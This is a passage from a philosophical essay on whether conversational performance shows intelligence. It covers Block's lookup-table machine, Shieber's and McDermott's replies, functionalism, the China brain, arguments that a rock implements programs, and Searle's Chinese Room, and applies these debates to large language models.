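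The tree version saves space. For each thing the judge could say first, the programmers store a single reply. Below each reply they store one answer to each thing the judge could say next, and so on. The machine only has to keep its place in the tree. In 1956, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched a machine with a stored response to every possible input, as Shieber notes in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), but Block was the first to work the idea out in detail.

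Either version can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, and a bigger one could do the same for any other fixed period. By the behaviourist's definition, the machine is intelligent. But Block thinks anyone who knows how it works can see it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and stored it for that point in the conversation.

Block does not extend this point to every programmed machine. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would be using its own intelligence, even though people built it, just as a child's intelligence is not really the parents'. He also distinguishes his machine from a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because a person at the other end hears the questions. The programmers of Block's machine never hear the questions and could all be dead before the test begins,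 so the machine itself, unlike the radio, has the capacity to give sensible replies.

Block says in a note that the machine's lack of intelligence doesn't depend on its replies having come from programmers. If a cosmic accident had produced an identical machine, with no programmers, it would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. If the origin of the replies did matter, the example would show only that intelligence depends on a system's history, and his conclusion about internal processing would not follow.

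### The player between two grandmasters

A critic might say that Block is giving "intelligent" a new meaning, since we normally judge people's intelligence by what they can do. Block replies with a chess story, which he had heard was true. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second, and plays brilliantly against both. He copies each of the first grandmaster's moves in his game against the second, and copies the second's replies back to the first, so the grandmasters are playing each other. Nobody who learns this still thinks Jones is a genius, so the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows facts about method to override an impressive performance.

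The story supports less than Block needs. Jones would lose if he played only one grandmaster, so he never had the capacity to play well, and a behaviourist can deny his skill on that ground alone. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) gives a six-line program that does the same with conversation. It passes two Turing tests at once by forwarding each judge's messages to the other, but with only one judge it would have nothing to say. These cases are good reasons to check that a test is properly isolated. Of these examples, only the table machine has the full capacity and, if Block is right, no intelligence.

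### Martians

Judging intelligence by internal processing can look like prejudice in favour of minds that work like ours. Block answers with a story about Martians who behave just as humans do. Psychologists from both planets then find that Martian minds work quite differently from ours, as though two teams of engineers had made different design choices. One team might have built a mind that draws inferences directly from English sentences, and the other a mind that first translates each sentence into an artificial language that makes its logical form obvious. The translation takes extra work but keeps the rules of inference simple. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this difference that the Martians are not intelligent.

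Psychologism allows for this because it requires only that at least one kind of processing cannot amount to intelligence, however good the results. The table machine is supposed to be an example, but many other kinds of processing may qualify as intelligent.

Block says little about what the acceptable kinds of processing have in common. He says his machine lacks a certain "richness", which might have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but admits that he cannot say much more. He compares himself to someone who refutes a definition of life by pointing out that it counts paper clips as alive, and who doesn't need a better definition to do so. This is a fair defence of his argument against behaviourism, but it leaves psychologism without a way to judge anything between the Martians and the table.

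### How big the table would be

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the thing. Block starts with an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them also make sense. If an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, the number of strings is

(10^15)^100 = 10^1500

The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. The tree version is much smaller, because only the judge's sentences multiply the branches. With 50 sentences from the judge and one stored reply to each, it has (10^15)^50 = 10^750 branches, which is no more practical.

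McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimates more carefully and gets a far larger number. He lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly common words with a few invented ones and some punctuation. That allows about 10^367 possible messages per turn. Fifty turns give a tree with about 10^18,350 nodes (McDermott writes 10^17,500, but 367 × 50 is 18,350).

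Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. The behaviourist is offering an account of what intelligence is, and such an account has to hold in every possible case. If intelligence were the capacity to reply sensibly, nothing could have that capacity without being intelligent. Block also suggests that the machine might fit inside something the size of a human head if matter in some region were infinitely divisible. Shieber points out that current physics rules this out, because the holographic principle limits the information in any volume by its surface area, however finely the matter divides.

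The argument holds even if the machine is physically impossible, but it counts only against defining intelligence by behavior. Turing's viva was a way to find out whether a candidate understands. An examiner who uses it as evidence can ignore a machine with 10^750 branches, just as a doctor can ignore a logically possible disease that no body could contract.

### What a short conversation can rule out

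Shieber turns this into a kind of proof. He concedes that Block's machine is conceivable, so passing the test cannot logically guarantee intelligence. He then asks how much weaker the guarantee must be for the machine to no longer be a counterexample. His model is the interactive proof, a method from computer science in which one party convinces another of something by answering unpredictable questions. Some chance of error remains, but asking more questions can make it as small as anyone likes.

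He begins with the step from a sample to a capacity. Suppose that having the capacity means replying sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. The judge tries k sequences at random, and the machine passes if it handles more than three quarters of them. The probability that a machine without the capacity will pass is less than

e^(−k/16)

That is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

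Shieber next works out how large a table with this capacity would be. Shannon estimated that each character of ordinary English carries about one bit of information, because the preceding text makes most letters easy to guess. There are therefore about 2^n ordinary passages of n characters, and a table that covers half of them needs about 2^(n-1) entries. To estimate how many bits the universe could hold, Shieber divides the volume of space that could have affected us since the Big Bang by the smallest volume that could conceivably hold a bit, and rounds up generously to 10^200. Since 10^200 is about 2^664, a table for 670 characters of arbitrary English, which is about 140 words or less than a minute of speech, would not fit in the universe. Under the holographic limit of about 10^120 bits, a table for 400 characters would already be too large.

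The result is remarkably insensitive to the physics. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the judge would need only about 4,000 characters.

It depends more on the judge. All 140 words must come from the judge, because the machine's replies add no branches, so a conversation would last somewhat longer than Shieber's minute. The words must also be as unpredictable as English in general. Most of the games in Jones and Bergen's experiment contained small talk, and "Hi, how are you?" takes up 16 characters but adds hardly any possibilities. A transcript does not convince anyone except the judge, because other readers cannot tell whether the judge had agreed the questions beforehand. Shieber compares such an arrangement to a rigged product demonstration.

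Shieber claims only that Block's machine is no longer a reason to deny that passing the Turing test is sufficient for intelligence. He does not claim to have shown that it is sufficient, and some other argument against its sufficiency might still succeed.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) explains why the growth of the table matters more than its size at any particular length. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if the resources it needs grow polynomially with the problem's size n, for example as n², and inefficient if they grow exponentially, for example as 2^n. Aaronson compares this to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. Doubling the length of a conversation squares the size of the table, while a program that applies the same rules at every turn needs only enough extra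 memory for the longer transcript.

Some philosophers and computer scientists conclude from this that, to explain how a compact program could converse as well as the table, we would have to suppose that it contains "representations of abstract concepts, capacities for learning and reasoning" and other things we expect to find in a mind. Aaronson finds the idea very interesting but declines to endorse it, since it would make a program conscious or intelligent *because* it was polynomially bounded.

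His caution seems right. ELIZA and Shieber's six-line relay are both compact. Compactness is impressive only when it comes with sensible replies on every subject, and then we should credit whatever makes that combination possible.

### A limit on size is a limit on processing

A behaviourist could add the missing condition to the definition, so that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without needing exponentially many stored replies or an exponential search. Daniel Dennett suggested this change to Block at a conference in 1978, and it fits a remark by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that the task of intelligence is to avert exponential search.

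Block answers that anyone who accepts the amendment has accepted psychologism. Two systems could give the same replies while only one of them avoids the explosion, so under the amended definition their internal processing determines which one counts as intelligent. He adds that the amendment is ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, a table for short enough tests might still count as intelligent. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, humans might not qualify, because our methods may also become unworkable on large enough problems.

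Shieber defends the condition as a precise way of saying that the system must not have memorized its replies. He agrees that it concerns the inside of the machine, but argues that a judge can establish it from outside, given a few hundred unpredictable characters at a time and a universe of limited size.

Block's and Shieber's arguments are compatible. Block has shown that "intelligent" does not mean "able to reply sensibly", provided that his machine is as stupid as he thinks. Shieber has shown that, for machines that could exist, sensible replies to enough unpredictable questions are excellent evidence against the one mechanism Block has ruled out as intelligent. Block's argument therefore defeats strict behaviourism, but it barely weakens the case for using performance as evidence of intelligence.

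### Whether the table is really stupid

McDermott's main objection is that the table might be intelligent, which has nothing to do with its size. He supposes that cognitive science one day produces an accurate computer model of Aunt Bertha, and that this program is as intelligent as she is. The program runs in a loop, reading a message, working out a reply from its stored beliefs, and updating those beliefs. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, often speed up a loop by writing out several rounds of it in full. McDermott does the same to this loop, however large the program becomes. He replaces the step that reads a message with a separate branch for each possible message. Within a branch the message is fixed, so he can work out the reply in advance and store it.

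After he has repeated this for every round that fits into an hour, the loop is gone and the resulting program is equivalent to Block's table. The original program stored in one place the fact that Bertha's husband is called Herb. The table instead repeats "Herb" in every branch where the judge asks for his name. None of these steps changes the program's replies, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which the program would stop being intelligent.

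The lack of a sharp boundary is weak evidence. An adding device that works in larger and larger blocks of digits also turns into a table by small steps, and few people conclude that the table adds. It is more useful to ask when the thinking happens. The conversion has to run the model of Bertha on each branch's message to work out the reply. If the model thinks when it runs, it thinks during the conversion, once for every branch, and the finished table returns the stored results.

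McDermott himself makes a very similar point about a table that actors write by imagining what Bertha would say. He argues that the table would only transmit the actors' thoughts, however long the delay between recording and playback, and he disqualifies it for that reason. The same reasoning seems to apply to a recording of the model's thoughts.

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but holds that it is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, and that the example therefore supports a form of behaviourism. This argument requires the machine to differ from an intelligent speaker in something it would say or fail to say.

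One candidate is that the machine knows nothing about events after its programmers finished. Block had already replied that a castaway who has missed twenty-five years of news is still intelligent. Another candidate is that the machine runs out of replies after an hour. But people die, so no human could pass a Turing test that lasted five hundred years. A critic can answer that people could go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory, never got bored, and kept the same mechanisms for understanding language. Block accepts that this may be true, but points out that the critic is now describing mental mechanisms, which a behaviourist may not do.

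Block also extends the machine beyond conversation. Our senses can distinguish only finitely many patterns of stimulation in a given time, so a table could in principle control a robot that acts as a person would in every situation. If that is right, the robot would behave no differently from a person within the machine's time limit, and Ben-Yami would have no difference in behaviour to cite as an objection.

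### A rulebook need not be a table

The rulebook in Searle's Chinese Room can be any program, though people often confuse it with Block's machine. The simplest program would look up a whole conversation in a list, as Block's machine does, but the rules could also require the person in the room to keep notes, repeat a procedure until some condition holds, or revise the rules themselves based on earlier conversations.

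The two arguments also reach different conclusions. Block thinks that one kind of program is unintelligent and that others may well be intelligent. In a note on Searle, he says that he would count some systems as intelligent even if a person inside them shuffled all the symbols. Searle thinks that no program is enough for understanding, so his argument has to work for the most sophisticated program anyone could write. Aaronson reports that critics complain that Searle's story encourages readers to imagine a program as simple as a giant table. A reader who is sure that the room understands nothing because it only looks things up has been persuaded by Block's example, and should reconsider whether the room would understand if its rulebook did more than that.

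Choi argues that any adequate rulebook must contain more than a table of answers. A Chinese speaker can ask for the sum or product of any two numbers, and there are infinitely many pairs. A table would need an entry for each pair, but a book has finitely many pages. The arithmetic part of the book must therefore contain a procedure that works for numbers its author never considered. Choi thinks the same is true of geography, history and every other open-ended subject, and uses arithmetic because no one can dispute that it allows infinitely many questions.

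As it stands, this does not defeat Block's machine, which only has to keep up a conversation for an hour. But even a finite table can be too large to store. A judge can type two 100-digit numbers in a couple of minutes. There are 10^200 such pairs, and each sum takes more than 300 bits, so a table of the sums would exceed even Shieber's generous limit on the universe's storage capacity.

A more serious gap in Choi's argument is that Aunt Bertha might decline to add 100-digit numbers. If the room only has to pass for a person, its rulebook could contain a polite refusal for all such requests and no procedure for addition. It would still need a rule for recognizing these requests, because there are too many to list. The argument is best read as applying to a room that gives correct answers, and in that form it is sound. Searle can still say that the person in the room can follow a procedure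 for addition without understanding the question.

### Retrieval and calculation in language models

For someone who accepts psychologism, it matters whether a language model retrieves its answers or works them out. A pure lookup table is easy to rule out. Choi counts 10^400 possible 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, while a large model has about 10^12 parameters. Most of those word sequences are gibberish, but the table would still be far too large without them. On Shannon's estimate, ordinary English carries about five bits per word, so there are about 2^50, or 10^15, ordinary prompts of only ten words. A trillion-parameter model with 1.6 × 10^13 bits could not store even a yes or a no for each of them, and users routinely enter prompts of several thousand words.

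But this excludes very little. ELIZA was not a table of conversations either, since it had some reply to every message with only about two hundred lines of code. A model could combine many memorized facts and phrases with shortcuts for fitting them to the prompt. It may also store parts of its training text nearly word for word. When it reproduces a published proof from memory, it is much like Jones at the chessboard. It cannot have done the unpublished physics calculations in TheoPhysEval from memory.

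Block himself suggested that a hybrid of this kind, with a modest number of stored trees and a bag of tricks like ELIZA's, could perhaps converse as well as most people do and be no smarter than the table. McDermott thought this badly underestimated the tricks. Suppose the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name again. A pure table needs a separate set of branches for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A program that stores the name in a labelled slot and reads it back needs only one set. This trick is also a small piece of ordinary programming, and McDermott warned that "one man's tricks are another man's trade". Nobody had a short list of tricks that would shrink the table to a practical size, and he expected that finding enough of them would mean solving the hard problems of AI.

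Training has since produced programs of a practical size that converse well, but it leaves no record of the methods they use. These methods could be as general as carrying digits in addition or as narrow as ELIZA's keyword matching, and they probably vary by subject.

Recalling an answer from memory should not by itself count against a model. Choi points out that people remember that 3 × 4 is 12, although they could get it by adding 3 four times. They know multiplication because they can also work out 743 × 862 with pencil and paper. Choi therefore suggests testing a system on problems too large for it to have memorized, and checking that each step follows from the one before by a regular rule. This works well for multiplication but is much harder to apply to a question about melting ice, which has no agreed list of steps and can't be made larger by adding digits.

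A model that says the water level stays the same may internally represent the weight of the water the ice displaces and use that to reach the answer. Or it may have learned that questions about ice in a full glass usually have that answer. This shortcut would fail if the ice had a coin frozen into it, unless the training text included that puzzle too, in which case the model might have learned another shortcut. Even if researchers found out which method a model uses, Block's notion of richness is too vague to settle how many shortcuts would amount to intelligence, or how general they would have to be.

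## Functionalism: states defined by their causal role

Block gave an example of unintelligent processing but could not say what all intelligent processing has in common. Functionalists approach the question through the causal roles of a system's inner states. They hold that a state is a belief, a desire or a pain because it plays the right role, whatever it is made of.

Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, shows how to define a state by its role, using a deliberately silly theory of pain. According to the theory, pin pricks cause pain, pain causes worry and loud noises, and worry causes a wrinkled brow. To define pain, we replace the two mental words with variables:

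There are states x and y such that pin pricks cause x, x causes y and loud noises, and y causes a wrinkled brow.

Someone is in pain if they have a state that fits x. The definition contains no mental words, but it requires the person to have two inner states, one of which causes the other. The philosopher David Lewis developed this method in the 1960s and 1970s and wanted to apply it to everything that common sense tells us about the mind.

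### A vending machine with two states

Block also describes a machine that sells drinks for ten cents and accepts nickels and dimes. Its "machine table" gives the output and the next state for each combination of coin and current state.

| Coin | In state S1 | In state S2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nickel | No output; go to S2 | Drink; go to S1 |
| Dime | Drink; stay in S1 | Drink and a nickel; go to S1 |

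The table fully defines S1 and S2. The machine is in S2 if a nickel would now buy a drink, a dime would buy a drink with a nickel in change, and either coin would put the machine into S1. Anything that fits this description could be S2, even the memory of a clerk hiding inside. The table defines each state only in terms of coins, drinks and the other state. We could describe S1 as wanting ten cents and S2 as wanting five. Block adds that no functionalist thinks a vending machine wants anything. Functionalists claim that a far more complicated table could define real desires in the same way.

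Hilary Putnam came close to this claim in "Psychological Predicates" (1967). *What Psychological States are Not* (Block and Fodor 1972) sets out the view in order to criticize it. On this view, every creature with a psychology can be described as a machine with a table of states, and each of its psychological states is one of the states in the table. Its senses supply the inputs, its outputs are instructions to its muscles, and its transitions between states may be probabilistic. The table has to be the creature's unique best description, because anything fits the table of a machine that stays in a single state.

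### How this differs from behaviourism

Behaviourists also define mental states by inputs and outputs, but they deny that the states are causes. Gilbert Ryle thought that calling something brittle only says that it breaks easily and does not name a cause of its breaking, and he thought of mental states similarly. Lewis's theory allows experiences "to be the effects of their occasions, and the causes of their manifestations", which he considered an advantage.

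Functionalists also define mental states partly by their relations to one another. Someone who wants an ice cream will reach for one if you offer it, other things being equal. As Block explains, they will reach for it only if they know it is an ice cream and not a tube of axle grease, and don't have a stronger desire to lose weight. Spelling out "other things being equal" therefore means mentioning beliefs and other desires, which functionalists can do, unlike behaviourists, because they define all these states together.

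It follows that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and still be in different states. Putnam's imaginary people who feel pain but have no disposition to show it are one example. A more ordinary example is a second vending machine that follows the table above but also tracks whether it has sold an odd or even number of drinks, so it has four states instead of two. Any sequence of coins gets the same drinks and change from both machines, so a behaviourist has to treat them alike. A functionalist can say that the second machine has a state that registers an odd number of sales and that the first does not.

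### Why the material should not matter

Putnam and Jerry Fodor used functionalism to argue against the view that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. Machines made of very different things can share a machine table, so there is probably no single physical state common to every machine in state S1. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, and Block and Fodor give three reasons to expect it of minds. After an early injury, right-handed people can develop language in the right hemisphere. Evolution often solves the same problem in different ways, so distant species may feel pain through physiology unlike ours. And if machines can have psychological states at all, someone could probably build one with our psychology but different physiology.

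Only the last reason applies to silicon, and it assumes that machines can have mental states. The evidence from injured brains and octopus brains counts against tying a mental state to one arrangement of neurons. But both kinds of brain are made of neurons, so someone who thinks minds need the specific powers of neurons can accept that evidence.

Lewis and Jaegwon Kim proposed that pain could be one brain state in dogs and another in people. Block objects that this does not explain what makes both states pain. Lewis answers that "pain" works like "the winning number", which may refer to 37 in one draw even though being 37 is not what all winning numbers have in common. He concluded that functionalism supports identifying human pain with a brain state, whereas Putnam and Fodor concluded the opposite. The disagreement matters little for machines, because Lewis too, as he told Block, takes having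 pain to be having some state with the right role, and a role does not have to be played by neurons.

### How fine the roles must be

Block and Fodor reject Putnam's version of functionalism partly because it has no plausible way to distinguish lasting states, such as beliefs, from passing ones, such as sensations. Another problem is that a machine is in only one table state at a time, but a person reaching for an ice cream has many beliefs and desires at once, and what they do depends on how these combine. A functionalist can avoid this problem by describing a mind as many states with separate roles, rather than as one state after another.

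Functionalism leaves open how much detail a causal role should include. On a coarse definition, a system has beliefs and desires if it has states that respond to evidence and jointly guide its actions in roughly the way common sense describes. A more detailed definition also requires perception, memory and inference to be organized in a certain way. A still more detailed one would require the parts of the system to affect each other as neurons do.

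Georges Rey complains that John Searle, in arguing that running a program could not produce understanding, treats functionalism as if it ignored how things are done. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rey's own version does not attribute thought to everything that passes the Turing test or model understanding on a conversation manual. Rey sketches a "modest mind" that perceives, draws deductive and inductive inferences, makes decisions based on its goals and its picture of the world, and processes language by translating it into and out of an internal code. He argues that to explain what it does, we would have to attribute to it the same states as to a normal Chinese speaker. Rey is right that functionalism is not behaviourism, but Searle's argument is about every possible program, so it would apply to the modest mind's program too.

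Andy Clark defends a finer-grained view that he calls microfunctionalism. He agrees with Searle that a rule-based program from the 1970s, which answered questions about stories set in restaurants, knew nothing about restaurants. But he thinks the problem was the type of program, which lacked the "variable and flexible substructures" he considers important in brains and thinks neural networks can provide.

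The choice of grain can decide whether a language model qualifies. At the grain of belief and desire, it might, depending on which states it has. At Clark's grain, a neural network is at least the right type of system, but someone would still have to find the flexible substructures in the model's trained weights. If the roles have to match those of human neurons one for one, the model fails, but so does an octopus. A functionalist who requires that much detail gives up most of the multiple realizability that made the view attractive.

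### The population of China

Even when functional roles are defined at the level of neurons, some surprising systems qualify. In "Troubles with Functionalism" (1978), Block imagined the population of China playing the roles of neurons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, each citizen has a list of phone numbers. At a set time, the citizens who stand in for input neurons call everyone on their lists, and anyone whose phone rings then calls everyone on their own list. Nobody needs to speak, because only the pattern of calls matters, and the lists make it match the pattern of firing in the brain of someone in pain. If pain consists in neuron-level roles, the population as a whole is in pain, even if no citizen feels any. Block doubted that this was plausible.

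Anatoly Mickevich's Soviet science fiction story "The Game" (1961) uses a similar arrangement for language. For four hours, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium do small calculations on binary numbers and pass the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The protagonist concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

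David Cole replied to such cases by imagining that each of his own neurons was conscious and aware of squirting chemicals at its neighbours. These neurons would find it implausible that their joint activity produced somebody who understood English, and they would be wrong. So our difficulty in imagining a mind made of phone calls is poor evidence that there isn't one. This is a good reply to the intuition, but it gives no positive reason to think that the population is in pain.

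Putnam had already excluded some of these systems in 1967. To avoid attributing pain to swarms of bees, he ruled that nothing that feels pain can have parts that would also qualify as feeling pain. Block answered with a story in which the matter in your body is gradually replaced by matter that tiny intelligent aliens operate so that it behaves exactly like ordinary particles. You would presumably still feel pain, so Putnam's exclusion looks arbitrary.

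Clark, citing William Lycan, concedes that a system with large functional units could have the right organization but no experience, and argues that finer-grained functionalism still holds. But each citizen in Block's thought experiment already stands in for a single neuron, so this defence works only if something happening inside neurons also matters.

Block's case is a much weaker objection to functionalism about intelligence. Suppose the population controlled a robot body and, through its phone calls, solved previously unsolved physics problems. The whole system would have the capacity that Block's own definition of intelligence requires, and it would use the same neuron-level steps as a brain. Someone could call it intelligent while doubting that it feels anything.

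### Whether a wall runs a program

In the early 1990s, Searle raised a more radical objection to functionalists who think of the mind as a program. They assume there is a fact about which program a system is running. Searle argued that for any program, including the word processor WordStar, there is some interpretation under which the states of his wall match the program's steps.

Putnam had given up functionalism by then, and in *Representation and Reality* (1988) he offered a proof of a similar claim. Suppose a rock is warming in the morning sun, so it is never in quite the same physical state twice. We want it to imitate a vending machine that receives a nickel every minute and so goes through S1, S2, S1, S2. We define S1 as "the rock's state at 9:00 or its state at 9:02", and S2 as "its state at 9:01 or its state at 9:03". The rock then goes through the right sequence, and each state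 leads to the next as the table requires. We could do the same for any program over a limited time. If inner organization is this easy to find, only inputs and outputs distinguish one system from another, so Putnam concluded that functionalism "would imply behaviourism".

David Chalmers and Block reply that a system runs a program only if it would also have made the right transitions on other inputs. At 9:01 the rock is supposed to be in S2, in which a dime would get a drink and a nickel in change. But if you drop a dime on the rock, nothing comes out. John Haugeland similarly argued that an implementation has to be a causal process that reliably carries out the right operations. According to Block, Searle acknowledges the requirement about other inputs but still denies that there is a fact about whether the brain is a computer, because someone has to decide to treat its states as symbols.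 Block thinks this is partly, but not entirely, up to us.

The requirement excludes rocks, but it does not exclude enough. McDermott imagines a program that models Aunt Bertha, then derives a huge tree of stored replies from it. Each position in the tree corresponds to one possible conversation so far, which would leave the program in a definite state, so we can group the positions by that state. For every message the judge could send, each group then leads to the correct next group and the correct reply. The tree therefore satisfies the program's machine table, including the transitions that would have happened on other inputs. If satisfying a machine table were enough, a functionalist would have to say that the tree has all of Bertha's mental states.

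To address this type of problem, Chalmers proposed in 1996 that a program's states should have several components, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system and affecting the others in the right way. The tree does not meet this condition. Bertha's program stores her husband's name in one place, so changing "Herb" to "Frank" there would change every later answer that uses it. The tree has no such place, only a marker for the current position and the stored replies. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) similarly require a system's variables to constrain each other and to respond in characteristic ways when one of them is changed. They argue that lookup tables fail this test. A functionalist who adopts this requirement can agree with Block about the tree and explain the verdict better than Block's vague remark about "richness" did.

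Some critics reject the appeal to other inputs. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, still use Putnam's argument to show that if running the right program were enough for consciousness, rocks would be conscious. Bishop had defended this argument against Chalmers in 2002. Suppose a robot receives a particular series of inputs, and we remove every transition in its program that this series does not use. The robot goes through the same physical steps as before, so it is hard to see how removing the unused parts could end its experience. This is a serious difficulty for a functionalist about consciousness, but not for one about intelligence. Intelligence is a capacity, so it depends on what a system would do in other circumstances, and a robot that could handle only one series of inputs would no longer be intelligent.

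### Labels and causes

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, restates the objection about interpretation. He argues that computation is a "mapmaker-dependent description" rather than an intrinsic physical process. Physical quantities vary continuously, and in his view there is no computation until someone who has experiences sorts them into a finite set of meaningful states. In one of his examples, people could interpret the same changing voltage as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or as stock prices. He concludes that computation cannot produce experience. He does not claim that only living things can be conscious, but says that a conscious machine would be conscious because of its physical constitution, not its program.

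Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner with a simpler example, an electronic gate that outputs 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for "true", the gate computes AND, because its output is true only when both inputs are. If 0 volts stands for "true", the same gate computes OR. They conclude that what a system computes always depends on someone's choice of mapping, although they grant that more complex systems allow fewer consistent choices.

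Ma and Kanai accept that the labels are arbitrary, but they distinguish them from the system's causal organization. Whatever we call the two voltages, raising only one input will not raise the gate's output. A functionalist needs only that pattern. Similarly, swapping the names S1 and S2 would change nothing about the vending machine. Someone must still choose where the system ends and which of its variables to study. But unlike a label, that choice can be wrong, because it may lead us to predict effects that do not occur when someone intervenes.

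This works well against the argument from labels, but the choice of variables remains a problem. Bishop and Nasuto argue that one mechanism can support several incompatible computational descriptions, even if evolution has settled what the mechanism is for. Ma and Kanai compare this to a heart, which is both a pump and a hormone-producing organ no matter who describes it. The comparison seems good enough for intelligence, since a computer that adds numbers and warms the room really does both. But a theory of consciousness has to specify which of a system's many causal structures determines what it experiences. Ma and Kanai suggest that measures of causal organization could identify the right level of detail, but acknowledge that different measures can identify different levels.

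### Verdicts on language models

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that models like ChatGPT understand, believe, know, want and intend. They start with everyday observations, such as ChatGPT answering a question, and then rely on connections between mental states, for example that answering implies knowing and knowing implies believing. A functionalist would use many of the same connections to define those states, but Cappelen and Dever call their approach evidential rather than functionalist. The difference matters because Block's machine also seems to answer questions. A functionalist therefore needs some reason to think that ChatGPT's answers come from states with the right roles before attributing knowledge to it.

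Other researchers think that language models lack several of the roles, including perceiving the world, acting on it in an integrated loop, managing goals and revising their own models. Bishop and Nasuto report that Griffiths and colleagues, who favour computational explanations of the mind, concluded in 2026 that current language models are not cognitive agents. This verdict depends on what we count as the system. A language model alone only continues text, but the software around it may let it run programs, read the results and keep a list of unfinished tasks. Functionalists don't care what plays a role, so they have no reason to ignore this software, and would judge it and the model together.

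Ma and Kanai's test raises a similar question about memory. They find that a standard chatbot does not meet their requirement across sessions, because its internal activity does not last. Engineers usually store some of the vectors a model computes for earlier tokens, but they could delete these and recompute them from the text with almost no effect on the replies. Ma and Kanai's requirement is for systems that might be conscious, but a functionalist about belief can require less, since a written record can play the role of memory if the system consults it at the right times.

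A lack of goals would weaken the case that a language model has beliefs more than a lack of senses would. The functionalist D. M. Armstrong held that the concepts of purpose and belief "must be introduced together or not at all", because part of what makes a state a belief is how it serves a purpose. If nothing in the model plays the role of a goal, then strictly nothing in it plays the role of a belief. But Lewis let a state count if it fit its definition closely enough, so a model that reliably carries out the task in its instructions may have something close enough to a goal.

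If it does, then to believe that floating ice displaces its own weight of water, the model would need a single state that helps to produce its answers to the earlier melting-ice questions about plain water, salty water and the frozen coin. If researchers changed that state and all three answers changed accordingly, a functionalist would have good evidence that the model has the belief. If each answer came from a separate shortcut, the model would lack the belief even if all three answers were correct.

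## The Chinese Room and the case against programs as minds

Searle would not accept even that result as evidence of belief. In his view, a person could carry out every step of a program, with all its states playing the right causal roles, and understand nothing of what the program is about. If he is right, understanding can't consist in carrying out a program, however sophisticated.

### The hamburger and the three batches

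*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) begins with a program, written by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but when asked, people answer no. In another story, the man is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves a large tip, and people answer yes. The program could give the same answers because it contained a "script", a description of what usually happens in restaurants.

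Searle used the name "strong AI" for the claim that a program like Schank's literally understands stories and also explains how people understand them. He had no objection to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for testing theories about the mind. He said Schank was not necessarily committed to the strong claim. Schank wrote in 1978 that his program understood stories, but by 2015, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that no computer can understand what you tell it.

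Searle tests a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked as the theory says. So he imagines doing the program's job himself, locked in a room and knowing no Chinese. Someone gives him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him what symbols to hand back. The rules identify every symbol by its shape alone. Without his knowledge, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the English rules the program and the symbols he hands back the answers. Eventually the rules, and his skill at following them, become so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's.

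The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. His English and Chinese answers are equally good. But he knows that the man in the English story left his hamburger, while he doesn't know that the Chinese story has a hamburger in it. The comparison is useful because the same person, with the same brain, produces both sets of answers. Searle says the difference is that he knows what the English words mean.

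Critics had told Searle that understanding comes in degrees. He agrees, and says he understands English stories fully, French ones less well and German ones even less well. But he thinks there are also clear cases of no understanding, such as his own with Chinese.

Parts of Searle's story had appeared before. Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill, and said that the visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine", a set of written instructions that someone could follow to play chess without knowing the game. In 1961 Mickevich imagined a stadium of students who translated a sentence without knowing it. Unlike Leibniz's visitor, who only looks at the machinery, Searle's operator does the machinery's work, so he can report whether doing it gives him any understanding.

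### The narrow argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the argument roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, some program gives an understanding of Chinese to anything that runs it.
2. I could run that program and still not understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The argument is valid, and because the first premise applies to "anything", one exception is enough. The second premise looks undeniable if "I" means the person in the room. Many critics reply that the whole system of person, rules and paper, not the person alone, runs the program and might understand Chinese.

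Searle means the argument to cover every program, not only crude ones like Block's table. A person could follow any program's rules without understanding anything, so a better program would only change the rulebook. Searle applies the argument to Schank's program, to ELIZA and to "any Turing machine simulation of human mental phenomena".

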